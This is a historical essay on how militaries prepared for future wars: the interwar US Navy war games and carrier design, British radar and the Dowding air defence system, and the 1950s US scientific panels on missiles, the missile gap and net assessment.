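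The raid showed what a carrier could do by striking first, but also how easily enemy ships could catch and sink one. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the fleet, devoted half of the final report to aviation and worried about the risks the carriers had run, while Pratt thought hitting the canal was worth losing a carrier. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (2026), Marcus Jones of the US Naval Academy notes that the official evaluations of this raid, and of a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, focused on operational shortcomings and passed over the strategic implications.

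Friedman points out in the Hoover Institution discussion that a navy that has paid to bring two fleets together for an exercise must make sure that they meet. War games did not have this weakness, because one side could lose track of the other. In one game, the American fleet slipped away from Pearl Harbor and went north, and the Japanese commander spent weeks looking for it.

### From the games to the ships

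The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left the United States 69,000 tons for carriers beyond the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The navy could build three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. In 1926 the General Board preferred three. Pratt, then running the War College, reviewed the results of the games and favoured five. Carriers of any size could launch about as many aircraft at one time, so five could get more into the air quickly, and losing one would matter less. The Board changed its recommendation in September 1927.

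The *Ranger*, the first of the smaller ships, was already unpopular by 1931, before she was finished. Her designers had given up speed and armour to fit in more aircraft, but the Panama raid had shown the value of a fast carrier that could operate on its own. Friedman's book is inconsistent about how much the games influenced the design. The main text traces the reasoning behind it to them, but according to a caption, the navy conceived the ship before the college had enough game experience to form a view of what a carrier should be.

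The college's next advice was better. Many officers wanted another carrier to stay with the battleships and protect the aircraft that directed their gunfire. In 1931 and 1932 Laning argued against this, citing war games in which carriers that stayed within sight of their own battleships generally lost their flight decks. In one game, scouting forces surprised all five Red carriers near the Red battle line and damaged every flight deck. The General Board chose two fast, protected ships of about 20,000 tons, the *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, and a smaller third one, the *Wasp*.

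The games also influenced the design of the flight deck. Under the early rules, only a shipyard could repair a wrecked deck, so one hit could remove a carrier from a whole campaign. The college proposed duplicating the deck's equipment, and the *Yorktown* had arresting gear at both ends to stop landing aircraft and a catapult in the hangar that could launch them if the deck was unusable. Her deck was a light wooden structure on steel supports, which the crew could patch with steel plates. The same design helped her sister ship, the *Enterprise*, to fight in nearly every carrier battle of the Pacific War. Some of these ideas also had other sources. The Bureau of Aeronautics had asked for the second set of arresting gear a month before the college made its proposal, and the navy's ship designers mentioned deck repair almost in passing.

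The most important game came in 1933. The war plan called for the fleet to steam straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, which officers called the "through ticket to Manila". In the game the American side beat the Japanese, but torpedoes and other underwater weapons damaged many of its battleships, and the nearest American dockyard that could repair them was in Hawaii. Captain Wilbur Van Auken, the college's evaluator, reported this in an analysis that went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. The planners then switched to a step-by-step advance that would seize island bases on the way, and from 1935 the largest game of each year included landings. The Marines made such landings their main task and sponsored the special craft they needed.

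The idea predated the 1933 game. Wong quotes a 1923 thesis by Chester Nimitz, then a student at the college and later commander of the Pacific Fleet, that called for "a series of bases westward of Oahu". An army officer who read the game's results remarked that the army had long known the Philippines would fall before the fleet could arrive. The game's contribution was to persuade the services to accept the loss of the Philippines and their garrison, which the new plan required. Friedman doubts that they would have agreed without evidence from a game.

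The college lost its influence soon afterwards. In 1934 the navy moved it from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations to the school system, and the college stopped citing games in its advice. Nobody has explained the change satisfactorily. Over the next few years the navy put most of its money for large ships into battleships. It authorised one carrier in the 1938 budget and no more until the 1941 budget.

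### What the games got right and what they missed

Nimitz told an audience at the Naval War College in 1960 that students had fought the war with Japan so often in the college's game rooms that nothing that happened in the war came as a surprise. In the better-known version, kamikaze attacks are the only exception. Logel has traced that wording to letters between the college and Nimitz, and dates the legend to 1962.

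The games correctly predicted that aircraft would be lost at an enormous rate. In 1931 the Bureau of Aeronautics calculated that the whole American aircraft industry would spend the first nine months of a war just replacing losses. Before the war began, the navy had programmes to train large numbers of pilots, while Japan had no comparable reserve once its experienced pilots were dead. The games also showed the importance of scouting, and the navy bought long-range flying boats and the ships to support them.

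The games prepared officers less well for what the enemy could do. Night torpedo attacks by Japanese ships were routine in the games, but the players did not know about Japan's long-range torpedo or how well its crews had trained for night fighting. In August 1942, off Savo Island in the Solomons, Japanese ships sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night. American torpedoes were often defective, running too deep or failing to explode, and the navy did not fully fix them until 1943. The games could not have revealed these defects because umpires applied an assumed failure rate. The 1923 rules, for example, assumed that half of the torpedoes dropped by aircraft would fail to run properly. As with the armies' manoeuvres before 1914, only live firing would have tested that figure.

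Americans played the Japanese side in the games and made decisions as Americans would. Lists of the enemy's characteristics included fanatical bravery, but no player proposed deliberate suicide attacks, and no game allowed for the possibility that Japan would refuse to accept defeat. The games also treated the European empires in Asia as neutral, so players rarely sent submarines against Japanese merchant shipping for fear of sinking British vessels.

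According to Captain Roncolato, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Fleet Problems historian Craig Felker argues that the navy's tactical focus kept its leaders from seeing the strategic importance of submarines, the role amphibious landings would play, and the supplies a long war would need. This conflicts with Friedman's view that the games led to the landings, but Felker studied the exercises at sea, which concentrated on battles between fleets, while Friedman studied the games, which covered whole campaigns.

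### Britain and Japan

In 1918 Britain had by far the best naval aviation in the world. Sims told a congressional committee in 1921 that the British were ahead in the air "to an extraordinary degree", and American officers studied a secret Admiralty history of torpedo aircraft. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the British. Van Tol likewise judges in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997) that carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and was rather less successful in the Royal Navy.

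Friedman attributes part of the difference to education. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he writes that students at the Royal Naval College in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of the course. But Britain had also put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force in 1918, which left the Royal Navy with a small budget for aircraft and little influence over their design. British carriers also had to operate in the Mediterranean and the North Sea, within reach of bombers on land, which was a good reason to prefer armoured decks to large numbers of aircraft. Because the two navies differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much was due to the games.

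Japan complicates the comparison further. Its navy played many war games and began the war with a better carrier force than the American one, but its most famous game was a failure. In the spring of 1942 its officers rehearsed the attack on Midway, and the umpires ruled that land-based American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the game's director, reduced the loss to one and let the other carrier take part in the next stage.

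Wong reports that Peter Perla, a leading authority on war gaming, defended Ugaki's ruling, which looks like self-deception. Perla's defence is that the ruling was reasonable because American B-17 bombers had attacked Japanese carriers several times without a single hit. It also proved correct, as no land-based bomber hit a carrier at Midway. The game had also raised the possibility of an American ambush from the north. Ugaki repeated the warning, but the commanders ignored it, and the American carriers attacked from the north-east. Minoru Genda, who helped to plan the operation, blamed the officer playing the Americans for giving a false idea of what their fleet would do by keeping it from coming out to fight.

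American umpires had also overruled the sinking of both carriers in Fleet Problem IX, and would later restore a sunken fleet in the Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002. Keeping a ship in play is often sensible, since a game that ends early teaches less, but it does harm when the commanders forget why the ship sank. After Fleet Problem IX the admirals argued openly about how vulnerable the carriers had been, and the navy spent the next decade trying to protect them.

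### Wartime learning

Friedman calls the war games' contribution to the transformation of the US Navy enormous and perhaps decisive. Nofi credits the exchange between the war games and the fleet, as do Thomas Hone and Mark Mandeles, who wrote a history of carrier innovation with Friedman. Jones disagrees, arguing that the decisive factor was an organisation that learned in combat.

Jones has strong evidence from 1942. At Midway, American dive-bomber squadrons were badly coordinated and the carriers had too few fighters to protect them. In the battles around Guadalcanal that autumn, carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, with no standard formation and unreliable radio direction of their fighters. The Japanese sank the *Wasp* and the *Hornet*, and the captain of the damaged *Enterprise* wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". In March 1943 the navy issued bulletins analysing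 the failures, and in the middle of the year it issued a new common doctrine. By early 1944 Task Force 58 was operating many carriers together, with radar plots and a steady flow of strikes instead of single pulses.

The two accounts conflict less if one considers lead times. A carrier took about six years from the first debate over its design to its first trials, so the navy had to fight in 1942 with what it had decided on in the 1930s. These decisions covered the number of aircraft each carrier could operate, flight decks that crews could repair, and a war plan built on island bases. The games affected all three. The navy wrote doctrine for several carriers working together in little more than a year once it had experience to draw on, but in peacetime it had too few carriers to gain that experience. Roncolato, who admires the games, says that the navy needed two years of intense combat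 to find the right commanders and doctrine.

The historians in the 2026 Hoover Institution debate disagree about how the games influenced the navy. Friedman describes the games as both a laboratory and a school. Logel thinks they worked mainly by giving officers habits of mind for deciding under uncertainty, and did not succeed as predictions. In support, Logel cites Nimitz, who told the graduating class five days before Pearl Harbor that the college had strengthened its students' reasoning. That speech is better evidence than the later legend, because Nimitz gave it before anyone knew how the war would go. Another essay in the debate argues that the games influenced the generation of officers who played them more than they influenced any particular decision.

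Any claim about the Naval War College's effect on officers' habits of mind is hard to test, because by 1941 every American admiral but one had graduated from the college, leaving almost nobody to compare the graduates with.

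## Building the organisation before the device: British air defence, 1934 to 1940

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Officials planning for the next war agreed, and came to expect hundreds of thousands of deaths within weeks. That forecast was badly wrong, but it helped to produce a defence that worked partly because the Royal Air Force (RAF) had practised using radar before it had any. The RAF assumed that radar would one day report a bomber's position and worked out what to do with the report, much as the US Navy's war games had assumed figures for future carriers.

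### Fifty casualties a ton

Officials forecast casualties by multiplying the weight of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950), in its chapter *The Expected Attack*, traces the casualty rate to eighteen German aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties a ton and the two day raids 121. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, settled on fifty, a third of them deaths. This was thin evidence. One of the day raids, on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people and injured 432, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). That was about an eighth of all casualties from bombing in Britain during the war.

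Between 1924 and 1939 the Air Staff raised its estimate of the bombs that might fall on London on the first day from 100 tons to 3,500, with 700 tons a day after that. The multiplier stayed at fifty casualties a ton. In the chapter *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss notes that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it had come from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, estimated that a sixty-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which matches 600 tons a day at fifty casualties a ton. In 1938 the department responsible for air raid precautions raised the multiplier to 72, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) collects the assumptions of that year, which included 24 deaths a ton. At that rate 3,500 tons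 would have killed 84,000 people on the first day, more than bombing killed in Britain during the whole war.

Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs on large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 (night raids, 1940–41) |
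| Most bombs on London in a day | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons (the largest German claim) |
| Total bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |

Titmuss blames the overestimate on uncritical use of the old figures, a lack of research into the effects of high explosive, and an exaggerated view of German air power. He gives shelters and evacuation some of the credit for the lower casualty rate. British fighters cannot explain it, since the rate counts only bombs that fell. The planners also had a more accurate figure available, the national average of sixteen casualties a ton from First World War raids, which is within the range for the cities in 1940–41. The match is partly luck, because the average included bombs that fell in thinly populated places.

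The forecast was also wrong about the kind of harm to expect. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between one million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee of psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one. Officials gave much less thought to survivors who would be homeless. The bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

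### The Tizard Committee and the Daventry trial

The RAF's exercises in the summer of 1934 seemed to support Baldwin's view. Even when the organisers told the fighter controllers in advance where the bombers would be, 70% of the bomber crews reached London without seeing a fighter, which suggested that better detection alone would not be enough.

Late that year H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, proposed a committee to study how recent science could strengthen the defences. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College, chaired it, and its members included the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Tizard also sat on the higher committee it reported to, so he could take its findings there directly.

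Newspapers at the time carried stories about rays that could stop an engine or kill a pilot. The Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, whether such a ray was possible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it was not, but remembered that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception. The two men instead proposed detecting aircraft by the radio waves they reflected.

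Hugh Dowding, then responsible for research at the Air Ministry, wanted to see radio detection work. Officials proposed a grant of £10,000 on condition that a trial succeeded, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. On 26 February 1935 a bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and an improvised receiver clearly detected it. By the end of July a small team at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, was detecting aircraft up to 39 miles away, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

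### Practising without radar: Biggin Hill

To intercept a bomber, a controller had to send fighters to where it would be several minutes after radar reported its position. In July 1936 Tizard asked the RAF to find out how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's approximate position when it was still ten minutes from the coast. The experiments began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London. Controllers used position reports like those they expected from radar to direct fighters by radio towards aircraft acting as bombers. They had still not used radar itself by April 1937.

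Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* reports that the fighters intercepted the bombers in 26 of 28 runs when the bombers flew straight from a known starting point at an agreed height. When the bombers could turn at will, the controllers had to work out a new course after each turn, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937, when the bombers could also change height and speed, the controllers were bringing the fighters within three miles of them in 17 of 20 runs.

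At first they used trigonometry and calculating machines, which were slow. Tizard suggested a rule that a controller could apply by eye. The controller imagines a line from the fighters to the bombers, notes the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sends the fighters at the same angle to the line. The two courses and the line form an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the apex together, and faster fighters get there first and can wait. If the bombers turn, the controller repeats the procedure.

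The trials also exposed faults in the radio direction-finding that located the fighters, and showed what equipment an operations room needed. A pilot three miles from a bomber could usually find it in clear daylight but could not find it in the dark. According to Purbeck Radar, the results persuaded Tizard that the method would work against mass raids by day but not against scattered bombers at night. He pressed for radar sets small enough for fighters to carry, but they were not effective until 1941.

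### From radar station to fighter

Dowding took over Fighter Command, the RAF's new home defence force, in July 1936, and the organisation that grew up there is usually called the Dowding system. It received information from a chain of coastal radar stations that faced out to sea. The stations measured distance to within a mile or two, but their bearings were so poor that a single station might place an aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true position.

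The stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London. Where they could, staff there located aircraft using the distances from two stations and ignored the bearings. If one station put an aircraft 50 miles away and its neighbour put it 60 miles away, they took the point at sea where a 50-mile circle around the first station crossed a 60-mile circle around the second. Researchers from the radar station at Bawdsey had found this to be the best basic method. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, Watson-Watt set up a group there for this research in 1937. The filter room gave each formation a track number and an estimated height and strength.

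The track then went to the operations rooms of the regional fighter groups and of the sectors within them. The group commander chose which squadrons to send, and the sector controller launched them and guided them by radio using the Biggin Hill methods. Each level received only the tracks it needed, so pilots heard only what affected their own flight. Because the radar could not follow raiders inland, the Observer Corps tracked them by sight and sound and reported through its own centres. All this had to happen quickly because a German bomber could fly from the Pas de Calais to London in less than 30 minutes, and a fighter needed at least ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet.

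The radar's height readings were often wrong, and its operators never became good at judging how many aircraft were in a formation. Some of the mass raids of 1940 saturated the reporting system. Scientists attached to Dowding's headquarters recommended dividing the filter room's work among the groups, but Dowding resisted until his superiors overruled him in October.

### How often the fighters found the enemy

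Accounts of the Battle of Britain, the German campaign in the summer and autumn of 1940 to win control of the air over southern England, often credit the system with intercepting 90% of raids, compared with about 30% for fighters without radar. RAF analysts who studied the records after the war found lower success rates. Between 8 August and 30 September, Fighter Command flew 34,967 operational sorties, of which 23% engaged the enemy. Of the sorties ordered up to intercept a raid, 31% did so.

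Both figures can be right. If a controller sends three squadrons against a raid and one finds it, the defenders have intercepted the raid but two-thirds of the sorties have failed. Dividing 90 by 30 does not show how many extra fighters the system was worth, because the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The wartime rate's fall so far below the 85% at Biggin Hill is not surprising, since controllers there handled a few aircraft at a time and did not yet have to cope with the radar's errors in height.

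Baldwin's prediction that the bomber would always get through was nearly right at night. Derek Wood says in the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought* that the government wanted a force that could stop daylight raids or inflict unacceptable losses on them, and that night raids were a later concern. When the Germans turned to night bombing in September 1940, most of their bombers got through. Dowding lost his command in November, and Campbell considers his slowness over night fighting one of the reasons.

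### What the wrong forecast bought, and what it cost

Early warning and fighter control were worth having whether a ton of bombs caused fifty casualties or fifteen, so an exaggerated forecast did little harm to this kind of preparation. The fear it caused probably made the money easier to find. The number of burial forms and hospital beds, however, depended directly on the estimate of casualties per ton.

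The same fear also strengthened the case for bombers. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF in the 1920s, thought the best protection against bombing was the threat of retaliation. Jordan's *Invented and Predicted Futures* describes a plan from that period for a home defence force of 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons.

After 1935 the scientists worked mainly on interception. Kirby and Capey say in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940* that this led to neglect of what the growing bomber force could do. Tizard's committee on air offence began two years after the one on defence, and Bomber Command acquired its own research section two years after Fighter Command did. In August 1941 a study of bombing photographs found that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The focus on interception was defensible, since Britain had to survive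 1940 before it could bomb effectively, but it left the bombers, the larger part of the planned force, unable to do their job.

The effect on diplomacy is harder to measure. Titmuss quotes Winston Churchill's recollection that any quarrel with Hitler made ministers picture "ruin and slaughter" in the capital. Churchill had opposed concessions to Germany, so he was describing the motives of people he disagreed with. But there was real fear inside the government. After the Munich crisis of September 1938, in which Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that air attacks could cause "a temporary paralysis" of parts of the administration. Only five radar stations were ready at the time. Campbell argues that in the following year the RAF's fighters and radar began to expand faster than the German air force's. If the forecast encouraged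 Britain to concede Czechoslovak territory, it also helped to provide the year in which the defences became usable.

### Germany and France

Germany had an excellent early-warning radar, Freya, but had not built an organisation to pass its reports to fighters quickly. On 18 December 1939 a Freya detected a small force of British bombers about an hour before they reached the German coast, but its operators had no direct way to alert the fighters. More than 100 German aircraft took off, and fewer than half found the bombers. Those that did still shot down about half of the British force, which shows that a poorly integrated defence can win when the attackers come unescorted in clear daylight. German intelligence also underrated the British system. A report of 16 July 1940 did not mention it, and another in August suggested that it would tie British fighters to their own sectors.

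France prepared for one German attack and had little left in reserve when a different one came. General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, expected the main attack to come through Belgium and planned to meet it there with his best mobile forces. The expectation was reasonable, and the German plan more or less matched it until February 1940, when Hitler moved the main attack south to the wooded hills of the Ardennes. A French staff exercise had found in 1938 that German forces could get through there to the river Meuse in about sixty hours. In March Gamelin added the Seventh Army, previously his main reserve, to the advance into Belgium and ordered it to reach the Netherlands. German tanks reached the Meuse on the evening of 12 May, the third day of the offensive, and crossed it the next day. When Churchill asked in Paris on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin replied that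 there was none.

British planners also wrongly expected bombers to come from Germany, too far away for fighters to escort them. After France fell, the bombers came from just across the Channel, with escorts, and British pilots soon had to abandon the formation attacks they had practised. But the reporting system could be extended, and by June 1940 new radar stations were covering the west of England, with their own filter room at Plymouth.

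### How decisive was the system?

The loss records suggest that other things mattered at least as much as the air defence system in the Battle of Britain. Churchill wrote that without the system "all the ascendancy of the Hurricanes and Spitfires would have been fruitless", and according to the Air Ministry's history, the Biggin Hill experiments developed the technique that won the battle. But the RAF lost roughly one fighter for every German fighter it destroyed, so neither side had a clear advantage in combat between fighters. Germany's best fighter could not fly far beyond London, which limited the number of bombers it could escort and let tired squadrons recover elsewhere in Britain. British factories and repair shops replaced aircraft nearly as fast as the squadrons lost them, but trained pilots ran dangerously short. In this account, the system's main contribution, still a large one,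 was to spare Fighter Command the constant patrols that would have worn it out sooner. Nobody can say whether the battle would have been lost without it.

Historians also disagree about how new the system was. Wood calls the decision to build a defence against daylight bombers "very, very radical". Campbell gives more of the credit to Air Ministry officers, among them Sholto Douglas, who arranged the Biggin Hill trials and later succeeded Dowding. Douglas was her father, but the letters she quotes support her on the trials. Jordan makes the most persuasive case, tracing the system to the London Air Defence Area, which Major-General Edward Ashmore set up in 1917. By 1918 observers reported by telephone to a central map table, and control rooms copied the parts of the map they needed. The RAF rebuilt much of this in the 1920s, when it expected the enemy to be France. Radar added the early warning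 that this organisation had lacked.

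## Expert panels and net assessment: missiles, precision weapons and drones

Henry Tizard's committee on British air defence obtained its radar trial within a few months, partly because Tizard also sat on the higher committee it advised. In the 1950s the United States government gave several panels of scientists similar access to decision-makers, and to secrets that few officers in any one service had seen.

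In routine staff planning, one office drafts a requirement and other offices comment on it, and most of them have programmes and budgets to protect. By the time the paper reaches someone who can act on it, the drafters have usually settled their disagreements by leaving things out. An expert panel is temporary, and its members return to their universities and companies afterwards. They can put the same question to every service and take the answer straight to the person who will decide, but they don't have to carry out their recommendations or find the money for them.

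### The weight of a warhead

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) climbs into space and falls on a target thousands of miles away. The US Air Force canceled its first study of one in the late 1940s, then paid the same manufacturer, Convair, to start again in January 1951. According to Neufeld (1990), the Air Force's official history of its missiles, the new missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time. That required a huge rocket with five engines and a guidance system far better than any in existence.

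In 1952 the Air Staff classed missiles as "just another type of weapon". Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the Air Force's research command, objected that a weapon able to carry a hydrogen bomb more than 5,000 miles was plainly revolutionary. General Thomas White, then in charge of operations on the Air Staff, left the policy alone. He wrote to Partridge, "I tore up reply to you. You have some very cogent points." Neufeld suggests that White was more worried about the Army and Navy taking over Air Force missions.

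In 1953 Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant to the Secretary of the Air Force, set up a committee of outside scientists and missile experts, code-named Teapot, under the mathematician John von Neumann. Gardner asked them how heavy and how powerful nuclear warheads would be in six or seven years. The first American thermonuclear device, exploded in November 1952, was far too heavy for any missile, but the committee judged that much lighter versions would soon be possible.

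A light thermonuclear warhead made both parts of the requirement easier to meet. Its lower weight allowed a smaller rocket with less propellant. Its greater explosive energy allowed the missile to miss by more, because the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. Fifty times the energy increases that distance about 3.7 times, so a missile that once had to land within 1,500 feet of its target could miss by about a mile and do the same damage.

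The committee reported on 10 February 1954, and the RAND Corporation reached the same conclusion that month. On 14 May, White gave Convair's Atlas missile the Air Force's highest development priority. Convair redesigned it with three engines. An official review released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, describes the Air Force's response as rapid and effective.

Some historians blame the earlier delay on officers who were attached to aircraft, while others argue that a missile was hardly worth building until warheads became lighter. The speed of the change in 1954 supports the second view, since the same general acted once the technical forecast changed. The committee's forecast was correct, but the committee was not impartial. Gardner already believed in missiles, and one member, Simon Ramo, was a founder of the company that the Air Force then hired to supervise the engineering.

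### The Killian panel

President Dwight Eisenhower asked for the next study himself. According to Welzenbach's *Science and Technology*, a CIA history, he told a committee of scientists on 27 March 1954 about a new Soviet long-range bomber, the Bison, and asked how to reduce the risk of a surprise attack. The Soviets had already acquired an atomic bomb years before the date that intelligence analysts thought most likely. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed to lead a study, but his colleagues first wanted Eisenhower's express endorsement, which they got in July.

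Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers and divided them into groups on offence, defence and intelligence. They worked for twenty weeks with access to every defence and intelligence programme and, by MIT's count, held 307 meetings with the organisations concerned. Polaroid founder Edwin Land ran the intelligence group and kept it small enough to fit in a taxi. Land recalled that when its members interviewed the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence, the officers could not answer basic questions.

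In late October 1954, before the panel delivered its report, Land and Killian proposed that the government build the U-2, an aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from very high altitude. Eisenhower thought the idea too secret for the full National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence decisions. He approved it and gave it to the CIA to keep it away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalry between the services. The panel also left its proposal for a missile-firing submarine out of the main report.

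The report, which Killian delivered in February 1955, began with a timetable of four periods. In the first, already under way, the United States could strike much harder than the Soviet Union but was badly exposed to surprise attack. In the second, from 1956 or 1957, the American advantage would grow and the exposure would shrink a little. In the third, from about 1960, the advantage would narrow, though the country would be better able to see an attack coming. In the fourth, which would begin within a decade, an attack by either side would destroy both. The panel recommended protecting the bomber force against the immediate danger and pushing every promising technology to make the middle periods last as long as possible.

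Putting dates on these periods let officials compare them with weapons' lead times. In August 1955 members of the panel concluded from new intelligence that the second period might end late in 1958 instead of in 1960. The Atlas missile entered service four years after the president's decision in September 1955, slightly before the panel's first estimate of when the period would end but nearly a year after the revised one.

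### From advice to equipment

On 17 March 1955 the Council divided the recommendations among named departments and asked for replies, with costs, by about 15 May. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) lists the assignments. Its *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) gives the decisions of 4 August: the departments would carry out 40 items, accepted seven in principle but put them off, and refused five. One refused proposal would have let anti-aircraft missile crews fire freely at aircraft above a certain height. When an adviser assured Eisenhower that a communications plan could go ahead under the existing wording, the president replied that he wanted to know whether it was done.

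A department could agree with a poor recommendation. The 40 items, for example, included support for a nuclear-powered aircraft, a project the government cancelled in 1961 before any such aircraft had flown.

The recommendation to give ICBMs national priority was not adopted until September. According to the National Security Council (1955) record, officials spent much of a meeting on whether the Defense Department should proceed with "all practicable speed" or "all possible speed". Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, thought the difference academic. Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting Secretary of State, considered it the essence of the problem, because the Defense Department already had about a hundred projects of "highest priority". Von Neumann pointed out that people further down the line, unlike those in the room, would have only the words to go by. Eisenhower's final order gave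 the ICBM priority "above all others" and told the Secretary of Defense to use "maximum urgency".

However, top priority is easily extended to more programmes. The CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) lists Eisenhower's later decisions. In December 1955 he gave a 1,500-mile missile the same rank as the ICBM. By January 1958 the programmes given the highest priority "above all others" included two ICBMs, two shorter-range missiles, the Polaris submarine, missile defence with early warning, and several satellites.

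| Preparation | Panel's advice | Decision | First in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 aircraft | October 1954 | late 1954 | July 1956, over the Soviet Union |
| Atlas ICBM | February 1954 | May 1954 (Air Force), September 1955 (president) | September 1959 |
| 1,500-mile missile | February 1955 | December 1955 | 1959 |
| Polaris submarine | early 1955 | January 1958 (top priority) | November 1960 |
| Radar warning of missiles | February 1955 | January 1958 (top priority) | late 1960 |

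The U-2 was the quickest because it was small, secret and under one manager. Polaris took less than six years, though Killian and Land had expected about ten. But the panel deserves only part of the credit for Polaris and the warning radar, which became top priorities three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The panel's influence lasted partly because its members kept advising the government. The CIA formed a permanent board mainly from them, with Land as chairman, and Eisenhower appointed Killian as his science adviser after Sputnik.

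Eisenhower had also hoped that scientists would calm the rivalry between the services. Christopher Capozzola, an MIT historian, notes that the rivalry had grown worse within a couple of years. The Air Force and the Army each developed a 1,500-mile missile. In August 1957 the Council decided to choose between them, but in October it decided to keep both until one had flown successfully.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

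In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel of experts whether to build shelters for civilians. The panel, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, widened its study to the overall balance of US and Soviet strategic forces. On 7 November, five weeks after the launch of Sputnik, its members told the National Security Council that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. They proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, including $25 billion for shelters.

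The intelligence agencies were nearly as worried. In their formal estimate of December 1957, they expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs by mid-1959 and thought it could have 500 two or three years later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to 10 to 25 missiles on launchers. The true number seems to have been about half a dozen, far fewer than the United States had.

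The agencies overestimated the number mainly because they calculated what Soviet factories could build. The Soviet Union had flown an ICBM in August 1957, more than a year before an Atlas covered its full range, so it clearly could build one. But the missile was enormous, took hours to prepare, and needed an expensive launch site that was hard to hide. Soviet leaders built only a few while they waited for a better design, and put more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When analysts found no launch sites, they could not tell whether there were none or they had looked in the wrong places.

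The Killian panel had used much the same method. The panel assumed in its recommendations that the national intelligence estimates were correct, and the estimates of Soviet bombers proved far too high. But spy planes and missile submarines were worth having however many bombers the Soviet Union had, just as radar had been useful to Britain however much damage a ton of bombs did. The Gaither panel's shelters, by contrast, made sense only if a large attack was likely.

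Better photographs corrected the estimates. U-2 flights showed in 1956 that there were few Bison bombers, and later flights found no sign of missiles deployed in large numbers. Few if any members of the Gaither panel had seen these photographs. Eisenhower had, and he privately cited them as a reason for doubt, but he could not do so in public. The flights covered only part of the country and ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. In August the first successful spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The first panel's advice helped correct the Gaither panel's mistake, because Land's group had urged the government to use the best available science in intelligence.

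Eisenhower declined the large shelter programme but accepted some measures to protect the bombers and speed up the missiles. During the scare he raised the planned ICBM force from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958 and to 27 in January 1960. The photographs arrived too late to affect those orders.

### Net assessment

Estimates of Soviet missiles alone could not measure the danger to the United States, which also depended on what American forces could do first. In net assessment, analysts compare both sides over a long period and look for lasting advantages and weaknesses. Suppose one side has 200 bombers and the other can destroy 150 of them on the ground. The threat is then the 50 that survive, and that number changes if either side moves its bases or improves its warning.

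In 1953 the Council had ordered a study of the Soviet Union's "net capability" to injure the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*. At the August 1955 meeting, Eisenhower complained that the study's planned successor might leave out American attacks. He argued that planners had to calculate "what we have done to them" before they could know what the enemy could still do.

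The Pentagon set up a permanent Office of Net Assessment in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015. The small office's director advised the Secretary of Defense, and Marshall thought the office should diagnose problems and leave the remedies to others. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

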